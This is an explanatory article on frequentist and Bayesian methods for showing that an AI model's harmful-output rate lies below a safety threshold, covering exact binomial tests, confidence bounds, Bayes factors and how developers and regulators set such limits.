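# Bayesian and frequentist tests that an AI model's failure rate is below a safety threshold

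## What does it mean to show that a failure rate is below a threshold?

AI developers test a model before release by sending it many prompts and counting how often it produces a harmful output. A statistical test then uses this count to judge whether the model's failure rate is below a stated limit. The two main kinds of test are frequentist and Bayesian. Frequentist methods are judged by how often they would give the wrong verdict if used repeatedly. Bayesian methods assign a probability to the claim that the failure rate is below the limit and update that probability as results come in.

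Suppose a developer may release a model only if it produces harmful outputs less often than once in 1,000 times. The developer runs 3,000 tests, sees no harmful outputs, and wants to claim that the model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. That claim covers every output the model would produce under the same conditions, most of which nobody will ever test. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 900 is over the limit, but it would still get through 3,000 tests without a failure about once in every 28 attempts. The developer therefore needs to justify inferring from the test results that the model's failure rate is below the limit.

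A trial is one test of the model, and a failure is a trial whose output the chosen grading rule counts as harmful. A set of n trials produces k failures, and it is called a clean run if k = 0. The failure rate, θ, is the unknown probability that a trial from a stated distribution ends in failure. The threshold, θ₀, is the rate that the model must stay below, here 0.001.

The words "from a stated distribution" matter because a failure rate depends on more than the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research group of the security company APIsec, makes this point about red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to provoke harmful outputs. The observed rate also depends on the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the kind of threat considered and the sampling method. Changing any of these four can change the rate even if the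 model stays the same. "Fewer than 1 in 1,000" therefore has no definite meaning until the developer specifies which prompts were used and how the responses were graded.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a test set, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A developer's claim about only the 3,000 prompts in the test set concerns benchmark performance, but a claim about release has to concern generalized performance. The generalized claim is also more uncertain, because a different sample of prompts might have given a different result.

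### The binomial model

Both families of method usually start from the same description of how the count arises, the binomial model. It gives the probability of exactly k failures in n trials when the failure rate is θ:

P(k | n, θ) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × θᵏ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The factor θᵏ is the probability that k particular trials all fail, and (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability that all the others do not. The fraction in front counts the ways of choosing which k trials are the failures. For a clean run the formula shrinks to (1 − θ)ⁿ. With n = 3,000 it gives these values:

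| True failure rate | Probability of no failure in 3,000 trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 74.1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.97% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.25% |

The formula assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure, that the trials are independent (one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely), and that the trials come from a distribution the developer has named. Even if some prompts are much more dangerous than others, every trial has the same chance of failure before the draw, as long as the developer draws a new prompt at random from the same distribution each time. Real test sets can break any of these assumptions, for example when many prompts are rewordings of one another.

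### The burden of proof

The safe hypothesis is that the model's failure rate θ is below the threshold θ₀, and the unsafe hypothesis is that θ is at or above θ₀. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, a model that fails at exactly that rate counts as unsafe. A developer who has to *show* that the model is safe must treat the unsafe hypothesis as the one to reject.

A developer can easily set up the test backwards, by presuming that the model is safe and looking for significantly more failures than a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce. With 100 trials and the usual 5 percent standard, it takes at least two failures to reach significance. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100, ten times the limit, will produce fewer than two failures in about 74 percent of such tests. The developer could then truthfully report no significant evidence of excess harm, but this result would be worthless as evidence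 of safety. Running fewer trials generally makes the result more likely, and running none guarantees it.

When the burden of proof is on the claim that a model is safe, a small test no longer favors that claim. A model with a failure rate exactly at the threshold has a 90 percent chance of completing 100 trials without a failure, so that result is only weak evidence that a model's rate is below the threshold. Kaur compares this to medicine, where early drug approvals treated the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, regulators came to require trials large enough to detect the relevant harm. The statistical mistake is the same, although the analogy doesn't prove anything about AI models.

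This burden can lead to safe models being rejected, as the table above shows. A model that fails once in 2,000 trials is comfortably safe by the developer's standard, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A rule that requires a clean run would therefore reject it 78 percent of the time.

### Two questions about the same count

A frequentist looks at the rule rather than at this one model. Let the rule be "release after 3,000 trials with no failure". How often would it pass an unsafe model? Passing a model whose rate is at or above the threshold is a false release, and α is the highest probability of a false release that the developer will allow. Among unsafe models, the one exactly at the threshold has the best chance of slipping through, and it does so 4.97 percent of the time. The rule therefore just meets an α of 5 percent. (Whether 5 percent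 is strict enough depends on what a false release would cost.)

The p-value applies the same reasoning to a particular result. It is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures in n trials if θ equals θ₀. For the clean run of 3,000, it is 0.0497. The calculation assumes a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, so it cannot give the probability of that rate, and 0.0497 is not the probability that the model is unsafe.

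A Bayesian calculates the probability that the model is safe. This requires a prior, which is a probability distribution for θ before anyone takes the trials into account. Updating the prior with the trial results gives the posterior. The probability that the model is safe, given the prior and the data, is the posterior probability that θ is below 0.001.

People who cannot agree on a prior may still agree on how much the data should change their beliefs. They can measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one exact failure rate than under another. A run of 3,000 trials with no failures has probability 0.223 if the rate is 1 in 2,000 and 0.0497 if it is 1 in 1,000, so it favours the lower rate by a factor of about 4.5. A shorter run is much weaker evidence. For 520 trials with no failures and the same two rates, Kaur computes a ratio of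 0.77 for the higher rate over the lower. This favours the lower rate by a factor of about 1.3, which is close to no evidence.

A likelihood ratio compares two single failure rates, but the safe and unsafe hypotheses each cover a range of rates. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under the safe hypothesis than under the unsafe one, with each probability averaged over that hypothesis's prior on the failure rate. Multiplying the prior odds of safety by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

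To apply the rule to a simplified case, suppose the failure rate could only be 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 1,000, so that the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio of 4.5. An analyst who began at even odds would end with an 82 percent probability that the model is safe, while one who began with a 10 percent probability would end at 33 percent. Both analysts have the same 3,000 trials and the same p-value of 0.0497.

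### What developers and regulators ask for in practice

The running example assumes a numerical limit on harmful outputs and a required level of confidence that the developer meets it. Actual rules seldom specify both. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, specified only limits in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. Its criterion for deployment was an answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries", measured on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions. It also set a limit of less than 1 in 2 for the dishonesty rate on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. xAI (2025) kept both criteria in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of December.

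The 1-in-20 criterion specified neither a number of queries nor an error rate. If xAI ran 100 queries and checked that the model answered fewer than five, a model whose true rate was exactly 1 in 20 would pass about 44 percent of the time. With far more queries, the range of true rates around 1 in 20 for which the result is uncertain would be much narrower. It was also unclear which kinds of prompts the rate covered. A critic complained in the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI had not specified whether the rate applied with or without jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

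The version of xAI's policy in effect since 30 June 2026 no longer gives a numerical rate (xAI, 2026). Under this version, the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists xAI among twelve developers with published policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and xAI's change does not show what the other eleven do.

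A Chinese national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), also sets a numerical rate. Since 1 November 2025, it has required at least 90 percent of sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed safety risks. The clause that sets this figure gives no error rate and refers to an appendix for the test method. The running example's threshold is nominally 100 times stricter than the Chinese one and 50 times stricter than xAI's old one, but the comparison means little because the prompts and the definitions of failure differ.

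European rules let the developer set the threshold. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments that companies can adopt to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, allow a safety margin, and release a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They may estimate a risk as a probability range or just as a word such as "moderate". The Code's glossary lists large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power among the features of a sound evaluation, but gives no figure for any of them.

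Companies must define the tiers in advance, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this important because it stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a deployment decision. It also matters statistically, because a developer who chose the threshold after seeing the results could always pick one that the model passes. For example, zero failures in 3,000 trials meets a 5 percent standard for a threshold of 1 in 1,000 but not for 1 in 1,500.

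Some legal definitions concern consequences rather than outputs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as xAI quotes it, defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Deriving a permissible failure rate from this definition would require knowing how often a harmful output leads to such an incident, and counting failures in testing cannot measure that.

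NIST has worked on measurement rather than on limits. In its February report, it urges evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose the model's assumptions. The report's summary covers how to estimate accuracy and its uncertainty, and sets no safety threshold. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST sought comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft of preliminary good practice.

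Even without an official threshold, readers could run their own test if developers published n and k. In a preliminary review, available as a preprint, Kaur examined nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one endpoint that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a rate of harmful outputs. Eight of the nine documents date from 2023 or 2024 and the newest from May 2025, so the finding may not hold for disclosures published in 2026.

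Kaur does not name that endpoint in the preprint, but elsewhere works through one that fits the description, from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. For four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Treating each prompt as a trial, Kaur gets a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the failure rate. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. The failure rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses, therefore cannot be calculated.

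## How does an exact binomial test show it?

A developer runs an exact binomial test by computing the p-value and rejecting the unsafe hypothesis if the p-value is at most α. Statisticians call the test exact because its probabilities come from the binomial formula rather than an approximation.

The p-value is the sum of the binomial probabilities of every count from 0 up to the observed k, all computed at the threshold rate:

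p = P(0 | n, θ₀) + P(1 | n, θ₀) + … + P(k | n, θ₀)

The sum includes counts below k because they would have been even stronger evidence that the failure rate is below θ₀. If there are no failures, only the first term remains, (1 − θ₀)ⁿ, which is 0.0497 in the running example.

With one failure, the p-value rises to 0.199, because it now includes the probability of exactly one failure, 0.149. With two failures it is 0.423. So if α is 5 percent, a developer who planned 3,000 trials can release the model only if it has no failures, even though one failure in 3,000 is an observed rate of a third of the limit.

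### Why the test uses the threshold rate

The unsafe hypothesis covers every failure rate from 1 in 1,000 upwards, but the p-value uses only the lowest, because the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is greatest there. To show this, we can draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each trial and count the trial as a failure if the number is below θ. If θ rises and the numbers stay the same, every failure is still a failure, and other trials may become failures too. The count therefore cannot fall, so the chance of seeing k or fewer failures cannot rise.

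A model exactly at the threshold therefore has a better chance of passing than any other unsafe model. Statisticians call this the least favourable case. A rule that passes such a model at most 5 percent of the time passes every worse model even less often, so the developer doesn't need to know how bad an unsafe model might be.

### How long a clean run has to be

Setting (1 − θ₀)ⁿ equal to α and solving for n gives the smallest clean run that passes:

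n = ln α / ln(1 − θ₀), rounded up

With α at 5 percent and a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the test requires 2,995 trials. With one fewer, the p-value would be just above 0.05. Kaur gives 299 trials for a threshold of 1 in 100 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000, so a threshold ten times stricter requires about ten times as many trials. Lowering α increases the number of trials much less, because n depends on α only through its logarithm. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, going from 5 percent to 1 percent raises n from 2,995 to 4,603.

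These sample sizes apply to one test of one kind of failure, with n fixed in advance. A developer who tests many harm categories, or who checks the results partway through to decide whether to continue, needs a correction.

### Power, and plans that allow failures

Power is the probability that a safe model passes, and it rises as the model's failure rate falls. Requiring 2,995 trials without a failure instead of 3,000 barely changes the chances given earlier, which were 74 percent for a model that fails 1 time in 10,000 and 22 percent for one that fails 1 time in 2,000. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a model would need a failure rate of about 1 in 28,400, about 28 times lower than the limit.

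Running more trials under the same rule makes this worse, because each extra trial is another chance for a good model to fail. If the developer demanded 4,000 clean trials, the model with a rate of 1 in 2,000 would pass just 14 percent of the time. The way to gain power is to run more trials and also allow a few failures. For each number of allowed failures, the developer looks for the smallest n at which a model on the threshold would pass no more than 5 percent of the time. The exact test gives these plans:

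| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Model at 1 in 10,000 passes | Model at 1 in 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% | 39% |
| 12 | 19,439 | over 99.9% | 82% |

Allowing one failure requires 1,747 more trials, but it cuts the risk of a false rejection from 26 percent to 8 percent for a model whose failure rate is one-tenth of the limit. Most developers with such a model would probably consider the extra trials worthwhile. If the model's failure rate is half the limit, the smallest plan that gives it an 80 percent chance of passing takes about 19,440 trials, more than six times the minimum for a test that allows no failures.

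No test plan gives a model just under the limit a good chance of passing. The chance of passing changes smoothly with the failure rate, so a model that fails 1 time in 1,001 passes only slightly more often than one that fails 1 time in 1,000, or about 5 percent of the time. A developer who expects to pass needs a model with some margin below the limit, and the table shows how much testing each margin requires.

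"Power" can also refer to the chance of detecting a difference between two models. Kaur calculates that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, gives only 22.6 percent power to detect the difference between failure rates of 0.5 percent and 1 percent. Reaching 80 percent power would take about 3,679 prompts per model. But AdvBench is more than large enough to show that a single model's failure rate is below 1 in 100 at the 5 percent level, which takes 299 prompts with no failures.

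### From a verdict to an upper bound

A pass or fail at one threshold is not much use to a reader who cares about another. The developer can give more information by repeating the test at every possible threshold and reporting the upper confidence bound, the failure rate at which the p-value for the observed count equals α. The exact test rejects every rate above this bound and none below it.

C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson introduced this method in 1934, and it carries their names. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, writes the one-sided bound θ_U as the solution of

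P(0 | n, θ_U) + … + P(k | n, θ_U) = α

If there are no failures, the upper bound is 1 − α^(1/n). With 3,000 trials and α at 5 percent, it is 0.0998 percent, or 1 in 1,002, just under the threshold of 1 in 1,000. If there are failures, the equation has no such simple solution, but software can compute the bound as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters k + 1 and n − k. One failure in 3,000 trials gives a bound of 0.158 percent, or 1 in 633. Testing against 1 in 1,000 and comparing the bound with 1 in 1,000 always give the same result because they are the same calculation.

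A developer can easily take the wrong bound from a software package. The usual 95 percent confidence interval has two ends and allows a 2.5 percent error at each, so its upper end is higher than the one-sided bound. The sample code in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) computes two-sided intervals. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper end is 0.123 percent, or about 1 in 814, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the model had failed a 5 percent test. Passing with the two-sided interval would take 3,688 clean trials.

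Two-sided intervals that do not split the error evenly have a subtler problem. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard, 2021) discusses it for the adverse events of a medical treatment. If researchers claim that the true rate is below the upper end of such an interval, their risk of being wrong could be anything from 0 to 5 percent. A safety claim concerns only one direction, so the developer should control the error in that direction.

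### The rule of three

If n trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate θ is about 3/n, which can be calculated without software. The exact bound solves (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When θ is small, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so nθ ≈ 3.

J. A. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand gave this rule of three its standard statement in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything Alright?* A review of drug-safety methods, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, says that the rule's origin is unknown and that the medical literature first discussed it in 1975. The rule is accurate even for small samples. With 20 trials, it gives 15 percent, and the exact bound is 14 percent. The rule is cautious because it slightly overestimates the exact bound, and this changes the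 result in the running example. Three divided by 3,000 is exactly 1 in 1,000, which is not below the threshold, but the exact bound is.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues used the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to check the claims of surgeons who had reported no disasters in keyhole operations. They collected published series of gallbladder and appendix removals with no reported loss of life or limb from a major blood vessel injury. The upper bounds on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. A bound of 12 in 100 corresponds to a series of about 25 patients, and a surgeon could complete 25 operations without such an injury even if the procedure were very dangerous. Eypasch and colleagues also warn that a high upper bound from a small series reflects a lack of data and does not mean that the true risk is high.

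The same arithmetic applies to the test sets that AI developers use. By Kaur's calculation, a model that produced no harmful output on all 520 AdvBench prompts would have an upper bound of 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174, which is nearly six times the running threshold. A model with no failures on 2,100 items, the largest of the eight suites that Kaur reviewed, would have an upper bound of 0.14 percent, or 1 in 701, which is still above the threshold. Those items are multiple-choice questions from the Chinese part of SafetyBench, so a failure would be a wrong answer rather than a harmful output. These bounds are based only on the sizes of the suites, not on any actual model's results.

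Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied the Clopper–Pearson interval to a single prompt. They sampled many responses to that prompt and computed a 99 percent interval for the probability that a response was harmful. Each trial is one response to the prompt, so the bound applies only to that prompt. They found no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). At 1.0 they found four, and the interval jumped when harmful responses appeared.

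A large jump in the upper bound is reasonable when failures are rare, although Nazeri and colleagues list these jumps among the method's shortcomings. If the running example's 3,001st trial failed, the upper bound would rise from 0.0998 percent to 0.158 percent, because a single failure is strong evidence after 3,000 trials without one. They also object that the lower bound stays at zero when there are no failures. That matters to someone trying to prove that a model is dangerous, but a developer trying to show that a model is safe needs only the upper bound.

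### What "exact" costs

An exact test never lets the chance of a false release exceed α. The chance is usually below α because failures come in whole numbers. In 4,000 trials, a model whose failure rate is exactly at the threshold would pass 1.8 percent of the time under a rule that allows no failures, and 9.1 percent of the time under a rule that allows one. To stay within an α of 5 percent, the developer has to use the stricter rule, and the unused 3.2 percentage points mean a higher risk of rejecting a safe model. The plans in the table above mostly avoid this problem because each uses the smallest n that keeps that chance within α for the number of failures it allows.

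In theory, the developer could raise the overall false release rate to exactly 5 percent by releasing the model with a probability of 43 percent after one failure in 4,000 trials. Gillibert and colleagues left such randomised methods out of their comparison because they can give two different answers for the same data. A regulator would probably not accept a safety case that depended on a random draw.

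The waste has led statisticians to propose less strict methods. One is the mid-p value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result:

mid-p = P(0 | n, θ₀) + … + P(k − 1 | n, θ₀) + ½ P(k | n, θ₀)

The Wilson interval relies on a normal approximation, which replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve, but it calculates the curve's spread from the rate under test rather than the observed rate. After n trials with no failures, its one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.645.

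Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for evaluations of language models and consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide. Thulin finds that in large samples, a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is on average about 1/n wider than its main alternatives, where n is the number of trials. With 3,000 trials, the extra width is about 1 in 3,000, which is a third of the example threshold of 1 in 1,000.

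For a release test, though, the narrower intervals don't provide the guarantee the developer needs. The table below shows how many trials without a failure each method requires at a nominal 5 percent level, and how often a model whose failure rate is exactly at the threshold would then pass.

| Method | Clean run required | Model at 1 in 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2,995 | 5.0% |
| Wilson | 2,703 | 6.7% |
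| Mid-p | 2,302 | 10.0% |
| Ordinary normal approximation | 1 | 99.9% |

With mid-p, the developer needs almost 700 fewer trials, but the real risk of a false release doubles. The sum here has only one term, the probability of the observed count, and mid-p halves it, so that probability can be twice as large and still pass the test. The discrepancy is smaller in plans that allow many failures, because the observed count contributes less of the total.

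The defenders of these methods reasonably judge an interval mostly by how it performs on average. In Bowyer and colleagues' main experiment on single models, the true success rate was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Gillibert and colleagues, whose review analysed 55 methods, let the true rate vary from one experiment to the next and found that mid-p kept the average error close to its target. They recommend mid-p for estimating a proportion in general, but think the plain Clopper–Pearson interval may be better for comparing an observed proportion with a fixed one under controlled conditions. Testing a model against a threshold is such a comparison. A guarantee that holds on average over many possible rates gives little assurance about a model whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and Thulin notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals for this reason.

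### Why the ordinary normal approximation fails

The last row of the table deserves a closer look, because the method behind it is the one most introductory courses teach. It estimates the failure rate as k/n, calls that θ̂, and adds a margin proportional to the standard error:

√[θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n]

If k is zero, then θ̂ and its standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. A developer who relied on this interval could conclude from a single trial without a failure that the model never fails.

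The method also goes wrong in less extreme cases. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, the nominal 95 percent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. Most of their simulated rates were nowhere near zero, so this figure greatly understates the problem for safety testing. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a set of 100 trials contains no failures 90 percent of the time. The interval then collapses to zero and misses the true rate, so it would be right only about 10 percent of the time.

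The normal approximation can fail even with thousands of trials. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks of that size, though they decline to name a size at which it becomes safe. In the running example, with one failure in 3,000 trials, the approximation gives a one-sided upper bound of 0.088 percent, so the model would pass, but the exact p-value is 0.199. A developer who used the approximation would release a model whose failure rate is exactly at the threshold about 20 percent of the time, while believing the risk to be 5 percent.

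The quality of the approximation depends much more on the expected number of failures than on the number of trials. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, 3,000 trials produce only three failures on average. Gillibert and colleagues found that the method did not control its errors even when the expected count was 32, which would take 32,000 trials at this threshold. The exact calculation takes one line of code, so there is no good reason to approximate.

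### What the p-value leaves open

Frequentist probabilities, as Bowyer and colleagues explain, refer to imagined repetitions of the data. If developers repeatedly computed 95 percent upper bounds in this way, at least 95 percent of the bounds would be above the true failure rate of the model tested. Any one bound is either above the true rate or below it, so 95 percent is not the probability that this particular bound is above the model's rate. Similarly, the p-value is not the probability that the model is unsafe.

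How much this matters depends on what share of the tested models are unsafe. Suppose a laboratory applies the 2,995-trial rule to 1,000 models, each with a failure rate of either 1 in 1,000 (unsafe) or 1 in 10,000 (safe). If half of them are unsafe, about 25 unsafe models and 371 safe ones pass, so 6 percent of the models that pass are unsafe. If 990 are unsafe, about 49 unsafe models and only 7 safe ones pass, so 87 percent of the models that pass are unsafe. The rule, its 5 percent error rate and the p-value of every model that passes are the same in both cases.

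A high p-value is just as easy to misinterpret. The model with one failure in 3,000 trials has a p-value of 0.199 and does not pass, but a safe model could easily produce the same result. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 would fail exactly once in 3,000 trials about a third of the time. Failing the test means that the developer has not shown the model to be safe. A longer test, planned from the start, might have shown it.

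## How do a posterior probability and a Bayes factor show it?

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that a particular model is safe, which an exact test cannot. The same calculation yields a Bayes factor. In the running example, the posterior odds of safety are about 19 to 1 and the Bayes factor is about 19,000, so a reader who confuses the two will badly misjudge the evidence.

### Updating a beta prior

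Analysts usually choose a prior from the beta family, because it makes the update simple. A Beta(a, b) prior has a density proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1)

The density is the height of a curve, and the area under the curve between two failure rates is the probability that θ lies between them. Bayes' theorem makes the posterior density proportional to the prior density times the probability of the data. For k failures in n trials, that probability is proportional to θᵏ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents:

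θ^(a+k−1) × (1 − θ)^(b+n−k−1)

This is the curve of a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) distribution. The developer updates the prior by adding the number of failures, k, to a and the number of trials without a failure, n − k, to b. The posterior probability that the model is unsafe is the area under the new curve to the right of θ₀.

The simplest choice is Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, which has the same density at every failure rate from 0 to 1. After 3,000 trials with no failure, it becomes Beta(1, 3001), with density 3,001 × (1 − θ)^3000. The area above the threshold is

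(1 − θ₀)^(n+1) = 0.999^3001 = 0.0497

The probability that the model is safe is therefore 0.950. The remaining 0.0497 is the probability that this model's failure rate is at or above the threshold. It is almost identical to the p-value, but the match depends on the uniform prior.

The developer can use the same curve for other limits. After the clean run, the probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000 is 78 percent, and the probability that it is below 1 in 10,000 is 26 percent. If a regulator wanted a stricter limit, the developer would only need to calculate the area under the curve to the left of that limit.

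### The directional Bayes factor

The Bayes factor measures only how much the trials changed the odds of safety, not what those odds were beforehand. Statisticians call it directional when it compares failure rates below a threshold with rates above it.

To calculate the Bayes factor, the developer splits the prior at θ₀ and rescales each piece so that its area is 1. The piece below θ₀ is then a prior for the failure rate of a safe model, and the piece above is a prior for the failure rate of an unsafe model. The developer averages the probability of the data over each piece, then divides the average for the safe model by the average for the unsafe model.

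For a clean run, the probability of the data at a given rate is (1 − θ)ⁿ. With the uniform prior, the safe piece has a constant density of 1/θ₀ between 0 and θ₀, so the average is

(1/θ₀) × ∫ (1 − θ)ⁿ dθ from 0 to θ₀ = [1 − (1 − θ₀)^(n+1)] / [(n + 1) × θ₀]

In the running example, this is 0.317. The unsafe piece has a constant density of 1/(1 − θ₀) between θ₀ and 1, and the average is

[1/(1 − θ₀)] × ∫ (1 − θ)ⁿ dθ from θ₀ to 1 = (1 − θ₀)ⁿ / (n + 1)

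This is 0.0000166, or about 1 in 60,000. Dividing 0.317 by 0.0000166, before rounding, gives a Bayes factor of 19,117.

*Binomial Bayes factor* (Pawel, 2025) documents a free function for the programming language R that does this calculation. The function uses a beta prior truncated at the threshold, uniform by default. To get the Bayes factor for safe over unsafe, a developer has to enter failures as the function's "successes" and select the directional test, because the default test is whether the rate exactly equals the threshold.

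### From 19,000 to 19

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. After the clean run, the odds of safety are 0.950 to 0.0497, or about 19 to 1. The Bayes factor is a thousand times larger because the uniform prior starts by treating safety as very improbable. Safe rates take up only a thousandth of the range from 0 to 1, so the uniform prior gives them a probability of 0.001, which is odds of 1 to 999. The Bayes factor multiplies those odds:

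posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds = 19,117 × (1/999) = 19.1

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys derived this odds form of Bayes' theorem in 1921, according to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015).

The developer doesn't have to accept prior odds of 1 to 999 that the model is safe. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) splits a prior into two pieces in the same way for normally distributed data, and treats the prior probability of each hypothesis as a separate choice. If the analyst sets that probability to the hypothesis's share of the original prior, the posterior odds are the ratio of the two posterior areas, here 0.950 to 0.0497, or about 19 to 1. If the analyst keeps the same two pieces but starts with even odds, the posterior odds of safety are 19,117 to 1, a probability of 99.995 percent. Starting with a 1 in 100,000 probability of safety gives a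 posterior probability of 16 percent.

All three analysts would report the same Bayes factor, so it cannot replace a probability of safety in a release decision. But each reader can get such a probability by combining the Bayes factor with their own prior odds.

### Why the factor is so large

*Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) describes the Bayes factor as a measure of how well one hypothesis predicted the data relative to another. Suppose that before every trial, two forecasters each give a probability that the model will not fail. One assumes the model is safe and the other assumes it is unsafe, and both update their forecasts as the results come in. Each forecaster's score is the product of the probabilities they gave to the results that occurred. The two scores equal the two averages calculated above, so the Bayes factor is their ratio.

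The forecaster who assumes safety gives the first trial a 99.95 percent chance of no failure. The other gives it 49.95 percent, because the average unsafe rate under the uniform prior is about one half. A first trial without a failure therefore produces a Bayes factor of 2, and 100 such trials produce a factor of 106. By then the second forecaster has learned that the failure rate must be low, so the two forecasts are much closer and the remaining 2,900 trials multiply the factor by only 180.

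The unsafe average is (1 − θ₀)ⁿ, the probability of a clean run for a model exactly at the threshold, divided by n + 1. If the only unsafe rate under consideration had been 1 in 1,000, the Bayes factor would have been 0.317 divided by 0.0497, or 6.4. The remaining factor of 3,001, which raises it to 19,000, comes entirely from higher failure rates. More than 99 percent of the unsafe part of the prior lies above 1 in 100, where 3,000 trials without a failure have a probability of less than one in a trillion.

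Most of the Bayes factor of 19,000 therefore reflects evidence against models that fail very often, and a developer would probably have noticed such a model long before the formal test. The clean run is much weaker evidence against a model whose failure rate is slightly above the limit. A clean run has a probability of at most 1 under any safe rate and 0.0497 under a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, so the likelihood ratio between the two is at most 1/0.0497, or about 20. If the prior's unsafe rates were concentrated near the threshold, the same trials would give a Bayes factor of about 20 or less.

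### Verbal scales

Researchers often describe Bayes factors in words. Jeffreys proposed the best-known scale for doing this. Kass and Raftery condensed it to four categories, then suggested a slightly different scale of their own.

| Jeffreys, as condensed | Kass and Raftery |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2: not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3: not worth more than a bare mention |
| 3.2 to 10: substantial | 3 to 20: positive |
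| 10 to 100: strong | 20 to 150: strong |
| Over 100: decisive | Over 150: very strong |

These labels work reasonably well when the two hypotheses start out about equally probable. The Bayes factor is then close to the posterior odds, so a factor of 100 means a probability of about 99 percent. With a uniform prior and a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the labels are misleading. After 95 trials without a failure, the Bayes factor is 101, which is "decisive" evidence of safety on Jeffreys's scale, but the probability that the model is safe is only 9 percent. That probability reaches 50 percent after 692 such trials, when the Bayes factor is about 1,000.

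The problem is worse when some trials fail. The following table applies the uniform prior to 3,000 trials.

| Failures in 3,000 trials | Probability of safety | Bayes factor | Jeffreys's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 19,117 | Decisive |
| 1 | 80.1% | 4,025 | Decisive |
| 3 | 35.3% | 545 | Decisive |
| 5 | 8.4% | 92 | Strong |
| 9 | 0.1% | 1.1 | Bare mention |

With three failures, the observed rate is exactly at the limit and the model is more likely unsafe than safe, but the Bayes factor is still labelled "decisive" evidence for safety. Even nine failures, three times the limit, give a Bayes factor just above 1. This is because the average unsafe model under the uniform prior would fail about 1,500 times in 3,000 trials, so nine failures fit the safe hypothesis better. Kaur finds a milder version of this effect when comparing two exact rates. A test with a single failure counts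 as evidence for the lower rate if the higher rate predicts enough failures.

The table mostly shows how strange the uniform prior is, since few people would expect a model that has already had safety training to fail half the time. But when someone reports "decisive evidence" without giving the prior, readers can't tell whether the result depends on a similarly strange one.

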